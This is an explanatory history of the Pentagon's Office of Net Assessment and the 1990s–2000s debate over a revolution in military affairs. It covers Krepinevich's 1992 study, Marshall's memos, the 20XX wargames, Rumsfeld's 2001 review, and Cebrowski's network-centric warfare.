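# The Office of Net Assessment and the 1990s Debate over a Revolution in Military Affairs

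## The Office of Net Assessment and its 1992 study of military revolutions

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in warfare so large that forces built for the older way of fighting can no longer compete. The usual example comes from the years between the world wars, when tanks, aircraft and radio made the German armoured offensives possible and the aircraft carrier began to displace the battleship. In the early 1990s, some American officials and scholars began to believe that precision weapons, sensors and computer networks were starting another such change. They and their critics argued for more than a decade about what the United States should buy, how its forces should fight, and whether the revolution was real. Much of that argument began with the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small Pentagon office, and its director, Andrew Marshall.

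ONA was founded in 1973 to do net assessment, which compares two or more countries' military strengths, weaknesses and trends over the long term to inform strategy. Ordinary intelligence work describes only the other side. A secretary of defense can learn little from a count of Soviet tanks in Germany until someone compares it with NATO's anti-tank weapons, the training and supply of both armies, and the trends on each side. Marshall, who came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force, ran the office from November 1973 until January 2015, when he was 93. The office stayed small, and in a defence of it the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put its staff at a dozen or so and its research budget at roughly $20 million.

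On 13 March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office disestablished. Under his memo, civilian staff would move to other jobs in the department, military staff would return to their services, and contracting officials would end ONA's contracts, Breaking Defense reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. A month earlier Senator Chuck Grassley had asked Hegseth whether the office was still necessary and which net assessments it had produced since 2007. But the memo also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office, and the Pentagon's chief spokesman promised that the office would be rebuilt, as Bertuca reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025).

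Accounts of what happened next conflict. The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office and downgraded it. The Department of Defense (2026), in a list of its key officials current to June 2026, lists the director of net assessment under former and disestablished positions, says both the post and the office ended on 13 March 2025, and names no successor. Both accounts can be right, since the department warns that its list is not comprehensive, and it may omit a smaller office under a less senior head. Most likely a reduced ONA exists, but the post that Marshall held, with its direct line to the secretary, is gone.

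### The Soviet theory

In the 1990s ONA took up a Soviet idea. From the late 1970s, officers of the Soviet General Staff wrote at length about a military-technical revolution (MTR), a fundamental change in warfare driven by new technology. The best known of them was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, Ogarkov argued that long-range guided weapons, unmanned aircraft and new electronic control systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times more destructive, which would bring their effect close to that of weapons of mass destruction.

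The theory centred on the reconnaissance-strike complex, which linked sensors, command systems and long-range precision weapons so that a force could find targets and hit them quickly. For example, a satellite or aircraft detects a tank column far behind the front. A computerized command post combines that report with others, determines whether the column is worth a missile, and sends its position to a launcher. The missile steers itself in the last seconds and arrives before the column has moved off. Armies already had versions of most of these parts, but the Soviet writers thought the speed and reach gained by joining them would be revolutionary.

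Andrew Krepinevich, an army lieutenant colonel on Marshall's staff, summarized these writers' predictions in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a study he wrote for ONA in 1992 and published in 2002. They expected attackers to strike across a whole country at once instead of fighting their way in from the border. The difference between front and rear would fade, and warning time would shrink. A defender who waited for the first blow might lose the means to reply, so even a state on the defensive would have reason to strike first. The writers also thought that nonnuclear strikes could win a war outright. They expected lasers, particle beams and robotics to come at a later stage. Krepinevich called these ideas thought-provoking but declined to say how many of the Russians' premises Americans should accept.

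The weapons in question were mostly American. In a foreword to the published study, Marshall recalled that the United States was laying the groundwork for the revolution while Soviet theorists thought about its long-term consequences. Krepinevich explained this division of labour by saying that the Soviet military put great weight on theory and was anxious. One source of the anxiety was Assault Breaker, a Pentagon programme of the late 1970s that paired airborne radar with missiles carrying guided submunitions, for use against Soviet tank formations well behind the front. The Americans saw it as a way for an outnumbered NATO to stop Soviet reinforcements, but Soviet officers had to consider what a whole army equipped like that would do. The Pentagon never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system, so much of the Soviet theory was about weapons the United States might build. Marshall's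 office concluded that further American investment in such systems would be useful because it would make Moscow worry more.

### How the study began

By Marshall's account, ONA had been following the subject since the mid-to-late 1970s. In the mid-1980s, Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf led a working group for a government commission on long-term strategy, with instructions to look twenty years ahead. They singled out three changes for special attention, including a major change in warfare that they expected during that period.

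The study grew out of conversations with Krepinevich. On 19 December 1990, as American forces gathered in the Persian Gulf before the fighting began, Marshall told a meeting that he meant to move beyond assessments of the Cold War balance. Two days later he asked Krepinevich to start thinking about how rapid advances in technology might change the way armies fight. When they talked again on 24 January 1991, a week into the air campaign against Iraq, Marshall wanted to know whether they were watching a real break in military operations, and how anyone would recognize a new blitzkrieg. He noted that military organizations had usually been taken by surprise in the past. The formal decision came on 1 August 1991, at a meeting where Marshall doubted whether such an assessment was possible and a small group of advisers told him to try.

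The political scientist Stephen Rosen, who had once worked for Marshall, concluded in a 2010 article on ONA's influence that the Gulf War was not a major factor in Marshall's thinking, and the dates support his conclusion. In *The Military-Technical Revolution (MTR)* (1992), the memo that carried the finished study to the secretary of defense, Marshall wrote that Desert Storm, the American-led campaign against Iraq, "had a major role in creating this consensus", but he was referring to the consensus among the people consulted for the study. The war helped to persuade them of something that Marshall had suspected for years.

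Most net assessments were written by one person or a small group and relied on secret data. For the 1992 study, ONA convened many panels from inside and outside the Pentagon and used very little classified information, because Marshall hoped the discussions would produce a shared vocabulary for talking about future war. The panels agreed that a period of major change had begun, but their agreement is fairly weak evidence that they were right, since one aim was to get people to talk in the same terms.

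### The argument of July 1992

Krepinevich wrote that an MTR occurs when armed forces build new technologies into their military systems and combine them with new operational concepts and adapted organizations, so as to "alter fundamentally the character and conduct of military operations". (An operational concept describes how forces would fight to achieve an aim with given weapons and organization.) The German case had all four elements. The petrol engine and the radio were the technologies, and the tank was the system. The concept was to break through on a narrow front and keep advancing with air support, and the panzer division was the organization that could do it. The definition depended on the size of the change, not its speed. Mobile warfare took a generation to replace trench warfare, and nuclear weapons and doctrine took ten to fifteen years to emerge.

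From the history of the past two centuries Krepinevich drew four patterns:

- Both sides may be slow to see what new technology allows. In the American Civil War generals kept to Napoleonic tactics against rifled weapons, at a fearful cost in men, and neither side gained a major advantage.
- One side may see it alone, as Germany did on land between 1939 and 1942.
- Several may see it together. The United States and Japan both built carrier fleets between the wars, so neither had at sea the kind of dominance that Germany enjoyed on land.
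- The value of a new weapon may be so plain that everyone able to compete does so at once, as with the atomic bomb.

Krepinevich relied most on the German case. France in 1940 also had tanks, aircraft and radios, but in his view it had prepared to use them to fight the First World War more effectively. Britain had gone further than France in its thinking, with some of the best theorists of armoured war and an experimental tank force, but it still did not reorganize its army around them. At sea, the Royal Air Force's control of the aircraft on British carriers held naval aviation back, while American naval officers judged a carrier by the number of sorties it could launch. The lesson was that a lack of money or equipment was seldom the obstacle. Krepinevich added that circumstances helped the innovators. The Treaty of Versailles had stripped Germany of its tanks and planes, so its officers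 had no old equipment to defend and were free to think about what they would want next. The United States of 1992 looked more like Germany's opponents in this respect, because it had a huge Cold War arsenal.

Krepinevich then named three areas of present-day technology. The most important was the ability to gather, process and pass on information, above all about targets, while denying the same to the enemy. The second was long-range precision strike, the use of guided weapons to hit individual targets from a distance. Together, these might let a force begin a war by hitting the things an enemy state most depended on, without first defeating the bulk of its army. The third was simulation, from flight simulators to networks that let distant units fight the same mock battle. Forces could use it to practise joint operations too large to rehearse in the field and to try out organizations that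 did not yet exist, though he warned that people had rigged simulations before to get the answers they wanted.

Krepinevich wrote that if all four elements came together, military capabilities might rise by "as much as an order of magnitude or more" over those of similar forces from the previous ten to twenty years. This is the study's boldest and least supported claim. He gave the estimate alongside his definition, with no unit or calculation. It resembles Ogarkov's tenfold figure, but Ogarkov was describing the destructive power of weapons, while Krepinevich was describing the capability of forces, which is much harder to measure. Krepinevich also expected the revolution to change how people measured military effectiveness, so it is hard to say what observation would have proved him wrong.

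He expected war to become a contest of "hiders" and "finders", in which anything large, slow or easy to detect ran a high risk of destruction. Some of the services' favourite equipment would become less central, including tanks, manned aircraft, big surface warships and large satellites. He did not advise scrapping it, because the United States had no rival of its own rank, its existing weapons compared very favourably with those of likely opponents, and technology was moving so fast that a force rebuilt at once might soon need replacing. Even in 1940, only some German divisions had been panzer divisions. Tanks would still have to take and hold ground, and in places like Korea and the Golan Heights there was no room to fight at long range.

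Krepinevich thought the revolution was at an early stage, but the easy victory over Iraq suggested to some that the gains were already in hand. He replied that American forces had needed nearly six months to link their systems together and had still used only a fraction of their potential. They had trouble hunting mobile Scud missiles, judging what their bombs had destroyed, and getting useful information to the commanders who needed it. Hardly anyone had written operational concepts for the weapons still to come. He compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where massed tanks first showed some of what they could do. By that analogy, 1992 was like the early 1920s, with another ten or twenty years of change to come, perhaps more. Marshall made the same comparison in his memo and extended it to politics. As in the 1920s, the country had no major enemy, faced the prospect of low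 budgets, and could not be certain how or when the revolution would develop. Its ablest potential competitors were its own allies, and Russia could probably not compete for a decade or more, so there was time to think.

Much of the study concerns how opponents might respond. Krepinevich observed that Iraq had neglected many simple steps that could have blunted American strikes. Others would dig tunnels, build decoys, jam sensors and keep moving. An army outmatched at long range could "hug" its enemy, closing in until missiles were of little use. States without advanced forces might turn to insurgency and terrorism to draw a war out, or acquire nuclear weapons as a deterrent. They might also lay sensors and mines across straits and coastal waters and cover them with long-range missiles. This was an early description of what strategists now call anti-access capabilities, the weapons and sensors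 meant to keep an opponent's forces out of a region. Two advanced powers would each depend on networks that the other could cripple with a surprise attack, and Krepinevich feared that both might keep their forces ready to strike at the slightest warning.

### The four questions and the change of name

For all its forecasts, the study existed to put some management problems in front of senior officials. Marshall told Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, on which page the four-page section about them began, and urged him to read it. There were four:

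1. How could the Pentagon identify the right innovations? Wargames, field exercises and experimental units might help.
2. How could it foster innovation? It might open new career paths, change military education, and protect and promote innovative officers.
3. How could it change the way it bought equipment, so that experimental units could get small numbers of new weapons to try out?
4. What part should allies play, and how should they and the United States divide the work?

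None of these is a request for a particular weapon. Marshall wrote that the priority for the next couple of years would have to be shrinking the forces without demoralizing them. Experiments with new operational concepts could follow two or three years later, once budgets had settled. He also admitted that the panels had explored a large war on land and in the air most fully, and had given far less thought to war at sea, war in space, and forced landings on a hostile shore. Information warfare, which might come to dominate the other kinds of warfare, had no agreed definition.

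ONA circulated the study in July 1992, and readers mostly liked it. This surprised Krepinevich and Marshall, because the study strongly implied that the services would need fundamental reform. A second, fuller assessment followed in July 1993. By then, some readers were taking "military-technical revolution" to mean little more than a revolution in technology, although Krepinevich had written on the first page that technology alone was not enough. ONA therefore changed the name to "revolution in military affairs" to reflect the importance of new concepts and organizations. Both terms were Soviet in origin. Krepinevich later switched to "military revolution", which was closer to historians' usage and had no Soviet associations.

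## Marshall's 1993 memo and the wargames on future war

A month after the second assessment, Marshall wrote an eight-page memo, "Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions", dated 23 August 1993, setting out his own priorities for what the Pentagon should do next. The military historian Christopher Lawrence, in a web post with the same title, calls the memo nominally the start of the RMA, though the study of July 1992 had already made much of the case.

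Marshall described the Gulf War as the "first trial of new technology and new ways of operating", and he thought that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach". Barry Watts, a former air force officer who had served two tours in ONA, reports both remarks in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (2013) and treats the second as speculation. Marshall said more firmly that, because the United States faced no large challenge in the near future, the most important task for the next few years was "a more active search for insights" into long-term changes in doctrine, operational concepts and organization.

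His reasons for putting this search ahead of large purchases are clearest in the "RMA Update", a memo of 2 May 1994 that appeared in part as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011). Early in 1994 William Perry, the new secretary of defense, had set up a steering group under Marshall to coordinate the Pentagon's work on the RMA. At its first meeting Perry asked whether the Pentagon's budget strategy was as good a bet as the Carter administration's had been in the 1970s. The Carter administration, he recalled, had maintained the size of the forces and their research while cutting purchases and readiness. The forces were hollow for a time, but when budgets rose the Pentagon could buy the weapons that research had produced. In 1994 the Pentagon was instead shrinking the forces and limiting purchases to protect readiness and research.

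Marshall replied that he would shrink the forces further if he had to, and even let readiness fall in part of them, to free resources for long-term goals and "the intellectual problems the prospective RMA poses". Official planning guidance dealt with two regional wars in the near term, against middling opponents who used no nuclear weapons and had no special technical skill. Marshall complained that the Pentagon paid little attention to the major competitors who might emerge in 20 to 30 years. He wanted the next 10 to 20 years spent experimenting with new operational concepts and organizations.

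Marshall accepted that the experiments would require some new equipment. But he thought engineers should design weapons to suit the operational concepts that worked best, and nobody yet knew which those were. Citing the 1920s and 1930s again, he wanted the United States to lead in concepts, organization and training even more than in technology. He was willing to accept a smaller force, perhaps one less ready for the wars of the 1990s, to pursue a revolution, though he could not promise that it would happen.

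Marshall called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture", plausible because several technologies were changing fast, and wrote that no one could foresee its character or outcome. In May 1995 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that ONA was investigating "the hypothesis" that a military revolution would transform war over the next twenty to fifty years. *Signs of a Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Association, 1995) reported two parts to the hypothesis: that forces would mostly destroy their opponents from a distance instead of closing with them, and that an early advantage in information might become as important as control of the air had been for the previous sixty or seventy years.

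The forecast period kept growing. In 1992 Krepinevich expected another 10 or 20 years of change, perhaps more. Marshall wrote of 20 to 30 years in 1994 and of up to 50 in 1995. The Air & Space Forces Association objected that "revolution" was an awkward word for something so slow. ONA defined a revolution by the size of the change, so a revolution could be slow. A bigger problem is that a forecast of up to 50 years is almost impossible to check while anyone still has to act on it.

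### The 20XX games

Wargames let ONA begin the search without building anything. In November 1993 Michael Vickers wrote a concept paper for the office on theatre war in 2020. It became a table-top game in 1994 and then a series of seminar games, in which teams of players talk through a campaign and decide what their forces will do. Vickers and Martinage count nine major games between November 1995 and December 2000, plus six workshops, in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series* (2001). The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, and the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) ran most of the series for ONA.

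The designers left the year as "20XX" to avoid arguments over when particular weapons would arrive, but they had roughly 2025 to 2030 in mind. They modelled the enemy, the "large peer competitor", on a rising China. It was an autocracy with a strong economy and an expansionist foreign policy. It had already absorbed Taiwan and was short of energy and water. In one scenario it invaded an independent Siberian republic, in what is now the Russian Far East, for oil and gas. In another it entered Kazakhstan for a pipeline and more water. In the third it intervened in an Indonesian civil war to secure natural gas. The designers chose these wars for the military problems they posed and did not claim that they were especially plausible politically. They kept Japan and a unified Korea neutral, which made it harder for American forces to reach the fighting, and they usually gave the competitor the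 chance to strike first.

A game lasted three or four days and had three or four moves. One or more Blue teams, representing the United States, played against one or more Red teams, with eight to twelve players on each. Most players were mid-ranking officers who already worked on future warfare. Australia, Canada, Germany and Sweden also sent people.

The series gave players more to work with at the start than most games about the RMA did. Vickers and Martinage complained that players in most of those games got updated versions of existing equipment and a handful of new weapons, and had to invent revolutionary concepts for them. The players usually just added the new weapons to traditional units. The 20XX designers therefore put players in a world where the revolution had already happened. They supplied nearly all the forces, a doctrine and a set of candidate operational concepts, which the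 players could build on or depart from. Vickers and Martinage thought the unfamiliar setting made players more creative because the old routines no longer worked.

Three assumptions stayed the same throughout the series:

- Nuclear weapons would keep wars limited. Each side would be reluctant to try to overthrow the other's government, and would largely spare the other's homeland, for fear of nuclear escalation.
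- Attack would generally beat defence. Sensors and precision weapons would work together so well that "if you can be seen, you can be killed". Missile defences would improve, but an attacker could fire enough missiles at one place to use up the interceptors there. If a port has 100 interceptors and each one stops a missile, the 101st missile still gets through.
- Stealth would still work, and forces would depend on it to survive. Better sensors would face better decoys, jamming and concealment, so no part of the battlefield would be completely transparent.

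These assumptions determined much of the equipment. The American fleet's capital ship was a submarine with several hundred missiles. Attack submarines towed unmanned underwater missile batteries into position, and the batteries could wait there for up to a year. Because the enemy could bombard nearby airfields, the air force had a long-range stealthy aircraft that launched, refuelled and rearmed a squadron of combat drones. The heaviest American ground unit used ten-ton vehicles, and only one in four had a crew. Another unit had nearly 800 soldiers in powered suits that let them carry more and tire less. The competitor relied on mobile missile launchers for most of its striking power. It could use its satellites, radars, drones, mines and submarines to find and sink most ordinary surface ships within a few thousand kilometres of its coast.

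On land, the designers gave commanders a problem they called the "time flank". A unit that attacked a nearby enemy gave away its position by moving and firing, and distant launchers could then target it until it hid again. If the attack took too long, missiles could destroy the unit even while it was winning the local fight. For the same reason, troops could seize ground much more easily than hold it.

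Vickers and Martinage drew several lessons from the wargames, including one about "invisible presence". The United States has often deterred attacks by stationing ships and troops where an opponent can see them, but this may not deter an opponent able to sink those ships in the first hour. Hidden submarines and drones might deter better, as long as the United States regularly demonstrated in peacetime what they could do. Vickers and Martinage compared them to the ballistic-missile submarines of the Cold War, whose power few people doubted even though the submarines stayed hidden. Visible forces could still reassure allies by sharing their risk.

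Another lesson was that an aggressor in such a war had strong reasons to strike first, with missile attacks on a neighbour's airfields, ports and power grid, followed by a quick invasion before help could arrive. After that, each side could stop the other from gaining anything. The neighbour's allies could occasionally hit the captured oil wells and pumping stations, and the aggressor could do the same to power stations and telephone exchanges. Neither needed much force to do this, so the war might be very hard to end, and frustration might lead to escalation. One remedy was a "porcupine strategy" of arming threatened countries in advance with drones, mines, air defences and anti-ship missiles, which would increase the invader's losses and slow its advance.

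Another lesson was that a networked force's strength would lie partly in data links that outsiders could not see and that changed during a campaign. Vickers and Martinage concluded that it would be very difficult to judge such a force's combat power, which ONA had to do in its net assessments.

These lessons differ in value because of how the games were built. The designers assumed in advance that attack was superior, so no game could test that idea. A Blue team that relied on missile defence could learn only that the designers did not share its confidence. The case for invisible presence follows almost directly from the assumptions, since ships that are easily seen and sunk make a poor deterrent. The stalemate is more interesting because easy attack does not in itself imply that wars will be hard to end, and the players had to work through the campaigns to see the connection. The first assumption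 still contributed to the stalemate, because neither side could end the war by toppling the other's government.

Vickers and Martinage thought the three assumptions were probable but acknowledged that they could be wrong. They warned readers not to draw too much from the games and suggested that later ones change an assumption or two. They had held the assumptions constant so that they could compare one game with the next. This is a reasonable way to explore a possible future, but it provides no evidence that this future will occur.

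The games' choice of enemy was also open to question. The assessment of July 1993 had described a "street fighter state", which could not match American long-range strike but would accept heavy punishment and fight in difficult terrain or attack civilians. It had also predicted that low-intensity war would remain the most common kind. Yet according to Watts, most of the Pentagon's games and analysis of the RMA in the 1990s concentrated on a peer with its own long-range strike. CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010) likewise describes the games as commonly assuming that both sides had long-range strike. This focus fitted Marshall's complaint that others were neglecting major competitors, but it meant that low-intensity war received less attention.

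### The Strategic Meeting Engagement

ONA also paid SAIC to work out how the United States might fight a regional power. The project drew on games and workshops held between 1993 and 1998, most of which the armed services or other Pentagon offices co-sponsored. They included army games on "dominating maneuver", air force games on alternative air forces, and games for the navy and Marine Corps. In 1998 ONA began a series of workshops to turn the best ideas into experiments. Marshall gave the workshops six questions, including what it would take to be better than future opponents, how to measure effectiveness and how to organize the units. Blackwell reported the results for one operational concept in *The Strategic Meeting Engagement* (2000).

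The enemy was an imagined Iran of 2025. In the scenario, one armoured corps invades the Caucasus around the Caspian oil fields and a second moves on the oil installations of the Saudi peninsula, while a third, lighter and more advanced, waits to reinforce whichever succeeds. Cruise missiles with a range of up to 2,500 kilometres and ballistic missiles, some able to carry nuclear warheads, keep American forces away from the region's bases. Iran's air defences aim to shoot down enough incoming weapons to make the air campaign costly, not to stop every one.

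In ordinary practice an army ships its forces to a nearby base, builds them up, and advances until it finds the enemy. Blackwell's concept combined these steps with the meeting engagement, a battle between forces that run into each other on the move, in a single campaign that began in the United States, more than 8,000 miles away in the hardest cases. American forces would first locate the enemy, then use long-range strikes and information warfare to steer his movements. Next they would open a safe air corridor and seize a landing area inside the region. Ground units would fly straight into combat and "swarm". They would converge from widely dispersed positions for hundreds of small engagements against the most important points, then move on. The workshops put the distance between engagements at about 80 miles. The last phase was whatever followed the victory, such as an occupation or peace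 enforcement.

The ground troops were there in case some targets were out of reach or too awkwardly placed for missiles to hit, or the United States had too few weapons to hit them all. Blackwell also gave the defender a better chance than Vickers and Martinage had. In the 20XX games, stealth always worked and missile defence could never change the course of a war, whereas Blackwell's Iran had learned to counter stealth and could shoot down a substantial share of American aircraft and missiles. ONA was therefore paying for games with conflicting premises, which suits an office exploring a hypothesis better than one promoting a settled forecast. But Blackwell made a large assumption when he wrote that American forces would no longer need to advance to find the enemy because their sensors would already have found him. If those sensors failed, small units dropped deep inside hostile territory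 would be in great danger.

Unlike the 20XX series, this project ended in proposals for trials with real forces, which could go badly:

- To test the air corridor, a Blue force with headquarters at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada would try to control the airspace between there and simulated landing sites around Fort Bliss, Texas, and Holloman Air Force Base, New Mexico. A Red air defence force would operate from White Sands Missile Range. A key measure was the number of ground combat vehicles that Blue delivered to the combat zone.
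- To test the landing area, army, marine and special operations troops would regroup into small units with very few headquarters above them, and deploy to Fort Hood, Texas, against an opposing force from the reserves. One transport force with helicopters and tilt-rotor aircraft would compete with another flying ordinary aeroplanes. In one trial, each would have 96 hours' notice to bring a brigade's ammunition to the National Training Center in California. The measures were whether the force survived and how long its supplies lasted.
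- To test the swarm, soldiers and junior leaders would start with board games. Platoons with stand-in vehicles would then practise dispersed movement between Fort Lewis and the Yakima firing range in Washington State. Live fire would follow, and finally exercises against a Red force that used precision strike, deception and information warfare. The experimenters would measure how lethal the swarm was, and whether the commander could tell which enemy units needed one.

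Blackwell wrote that an enemy who accepted battle with such a force "will be defeated in detail", meaning piece by piece. The proposed trials would test this prediction. He thought they might require a permanent joint command for experiments, as well as political patience, since successful military transformations had usually taken a decade or more.

### Historical studies and conferences

The same project included historical case studies of experimentation, and its model was the American navy between the world wars. Blackwell concluded from these and other studies that innovation works best when it comes from established professional officers, although carrying it through often takes a bureaucratic revolution.

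ONA also helped the Army War College hold a strategy conference on 26–28 April 1994, where Michael Mazarr presented *A Framework for Defense Planning* (1994). In another conference paper, Jeffrey Cooper warned that defining the RMA by its technology might lead the Pentagon to look for a single "silver bullet" and shift attention away from strategy, doctrine and organization.

In November 1996 ONA commissioned a conference in Warrenton, Virginia, to assess progress in the study of the RMA. Brown and Furrow, in *Revolution in Military Affairs Conference* (1997), record that Marshall opened it with his usual comparison to the 1920s. He said that the studies had produced several hypotheses but no definite conclusions, and that it was time to move towards experimental units. He also suggested that this revolution could go deeper than the last one, in which the tank and the carrier had added new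 arms to services whose basic operations stayed the same. In his view, the coming changes might alter the organization and perhaps even the purpose of the military.

The political scientist Eliot Cohen described four types of participant in the debate. The "Owens Clone", named after Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed that the revolution had already begun, that it rested on information technology, and that the task was to build the right system. The "Uncertain Revolutionary" saw the revolution as one in a continuing series and wanted many experiments. The "Gulf War Veteran" thought the change was already under way, and the "Skeptic" denied that there was a revolution. Marshall's memos put him closest to the "Uncertain Revolutionary".

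Most participants agreed that it was time to test the new concepts. The army and the marines were running large experiments, but both noted that these differed from true RMA experiments. There had been little progress on measures of effectiveness for a revolutionary force, or on models to simulate one. Brown and Furrow compared the situation to planning the Second World War with models from the First. Some participants feared that the United States would commit to one set of concepts too early, and that a rival who waited would then overtake it with better ones. Others thought the work had neglected small wars and taken too Western and high-tech a view of the future. At a follow-up meeting in ONA's offices on 20 December, the group discussed creating a Red team that would fight the American side with novel methods that did not depend on technology.

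## From the memo to Rumsfeld's transformation and Cebrowski's office

In November 1996, the Pentagon began its first Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR), a study of strategy, forces and budgets that Congress required every four years. Secretary of Defense William Cohen published the results in May 1997 and declared that the information revolution was creating an RMA that would fundamentally change how American forces fought. Marshall had called this a conjecture. Despite this declaration, Cohen planned much as before. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mixed Signals From the Quadrennial Review* (1997) noted that the review kept the requirement to win two major wars almost at once. Marshall had complained about this kind of planning in 1994.

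Congress had also set up a National Defense Panel to give a second opinion, and its members included Krepinevich, by then the head of CSBA. In December 1997 the panel suggested that the two-war requirement had become a way to justify existing forces, and proposed spending $5 billion to $10 billion a year on transformation. Many in Congress liked this thinking. That year the House defence committee authorized $10 million for a centre under ONA that would develop new operational concepts, on the model of RAND in the early 1950s, according to *Quiet Transformation* (Maddrell, 2003), a National War College student paper. But Cohen rarely consulted Marshall, and in September 2000 he reduced ONA's influence by revising its charter.

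### The review of 2001

Donald Rumsfeld became secretary of defense in January 2001 and at first proposed that Marshall write the core of a new strategic review. This alarmed the services, which knew Marshall thought they were preparing for the wrong wars. By Maddrell's account, the service chiefs complained at a closed meeting that they had been unable to contribute to Marshall's paper or read it, and Rumsfeld replied that none of them had asked for a copy. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called ONA's view of the Chinese threat "overstated". After reports that Marshall wanted more B-2 bombers, the air force's General John Jumper said the service already had roughly the right mix of aircraft. On 5 July a Pentagon spokesman told journalists that no document called "Rumsfeld's Strategic Review" existed or ever would. Maddrell suspected that much of the anger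 was really about Rumsfeld's wish for stronger civilian control of the services.

Rumsfeld submitted the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) to Congress on 30 September, nineteen days after the 11 September attacks. Officials had begun work on the strategy before the attacks. The report replaced planning against particular enemies with planning against the methods that any enemy might use. It set six transformation goals for the services and required them to write "roadmaps" for reaching those goals. But it left the forces about the same size, with ten active army divisions and twelve aircraft carriers.

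Did these goals come from ONA? Vickers and Martinage, who helped run the 20XX games, wrote in December 2001 that the challenges in their games were "essentially identical" to those in the review. The two lists do overlap, but less than this suggests:

| Challenge in the 20XX games | Nearest goal in the 2001 review |
|---|---|
| Defend homelands against many kinds of attack | Protect bases at home and abroad, and defeat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
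| Project power over long distances against anti-access capabilities, including inland and in cities | Project and sustain forces against anti-access capabilities |
| Fight in space and with information, and keep both kinds of system working | Protect information systems and conduct information operations; improve space systems and their survival |
| Fight with large numbers of unmanned systems | None |
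| Conduct dispersed operations and fight network against network | Link the services' information systems (a partial match) |
| None | Deny enemies sanctuary through constant surveillance and rapid precision strike |

The goal in the last row resembles the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, which ONA had also studied. But Vickers and Martinage published their list after the review, so the review could have affected their wording, and they had an interest in showing that the games mattered. By 2001 other people had been writing about anti-access capabilities and space for years.

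Because the services' research and programmes matched ONA's studies, Maddrell concluded that the office had significantly influenced policy. This argument has the same weakness, and two of the three studies she chose came out in 2002, too late to influence the review. ONA's own staff told her that their assessments were not prescriptive and that their favourite words were "could" and "might". Skypek was more careful in his master's thesis, *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy* (2007), which was based on documents and interviews. He found that the office's influence depended on the secretary, and was high under Rumsfeld and Harold Brown and low under Caspar Weinberger and Cohen. He wrote that its work had at times "paralleled" policy, and named the 2001 review as an example.

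The best evidence of ONA's influence is that Krepinevich sat on the 1997 panel and that Rumsfeld turned to Marshall in his first months in office. ONA probably did much to determine which problems senior officials worried about, but the case that it shaped what they bought is much weaker.

### The Office of Force Transformation

The review also called for a new office to promote transformation. Rumsfeld set up the Office of Force Transformation (OFT) on 26 November 2001 and named Arthur Cebrowski its director. Cebrowski, a retired vice admiral and naval aviator, had just stepped down as president of the Naval War College. He reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary. His job was to monitor the services' experiments, evaluate their plans and recommend ways to fit the plans together, according to the Department of Defense's *Cebrowski Appointed as Director of Force Transformation*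 (2001).

OFT had 18 employees and $20 million a year, about the same resources as ONA. It could not cancel a service's programme or pay for a large one of its own. It sponsored small projects, including an experiment in getting satellites to serve commanders in the field and a supply system in which any unit could draw supplies from any other. Philip Coyle, an adviser at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank, thought OFT's size had hindered it. "It's very hard to get anything done without real money," he told Nextgov (*DOD's Office of Force Transformation to close*, 2006).

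Cebrowski left because of illness early in 2005 and died that November. Rumsfeld never appointed a permanent successor. On 28 August 2006 Eric Edelman, the under secretary for policy, announced that OFT would close. Defense Industry Daily's *US Office of Force Transformation to Close Oct. 1, 2006* (2006) gave the closing date as 1 October. The Pentagon moved OFT's studies to its policy office and its projects to the acquisition side. *Pentagon Closing Transformation Shop* (2006) reported that Thomas Barnett, a strategist long allied with Cebrowski, took the closure as a sign of success because Cebrowski's ideas were "everywhere now". But Nextgov's *Defense transformation searches for new identity* (2007) found that more than seven months after the announcement, the Pentagon had still not settled what the successor office was for.

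### Network-centric warfare

Cebrowski brought to the office a theory that he and John Garstka, a Pentagon official, had published in January 1998. Their article, "Network-Centric Warfare: Its Origins and Future", appeared in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They argued that forces gain combat power when data networks link them, so militaries should think less about individual ships, tanks and aircraft and more about the network that joins them. They took much of their evidence from business, where some companies had used information networks to dominate their markets.

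OFT set out a fuller version in January 2005 in a booklet, *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. The theory is a chain of causes, and an imaginary case shows how each leads to the next:

1. **Networking.** A scout platoon, a drone, an artillery battery and a tank battalion all join one data network.
2. **Information sharing.** The scouts see enemy vehicles approaching a bridge. Their report reaches everyone at once, without going up to headquarters and down again.
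3. **Shared awareness.** The drone confirms the report, and all the units now see the same map, with their own positions and the enemy's.
4. **Self-synchronization.** The units coordinate without orders from above. The battery shells the bridge and the battalion blocks the road beyond it, because each can see what the other is doing and both know what their commander wants.
5. **Speed of command.** The force turns its better information into action within minutes, before the enemy can change his plan.
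6. **Greater effectiveness.** The force destroys more of the enemy and loses less of its own strength.

The chain can break at any point. If scouts mistake refugees for soldiers, the network spreads the mistake faster. Two units may look at the same map and draw different conclusions, or a commander may see everything and forbid anyone to move without permission. Even if each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 33% of the time.

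The Office of Force Transformation called these claims a "working hypothesis" and insisted that people's behaviour mattered more than the equipment. Alberts, Garstka and Stein had been just as modest in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), writing that nobody was yet an expert on the subject and that it was still "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality". But in March 2003 Cebrowski told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there was "a mountain of evidence" for the power of networks. Network-centric warfare was also hard to define. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, an article in its favour, argued that it could have no definition at all, because "concepts and definitions are enemies".

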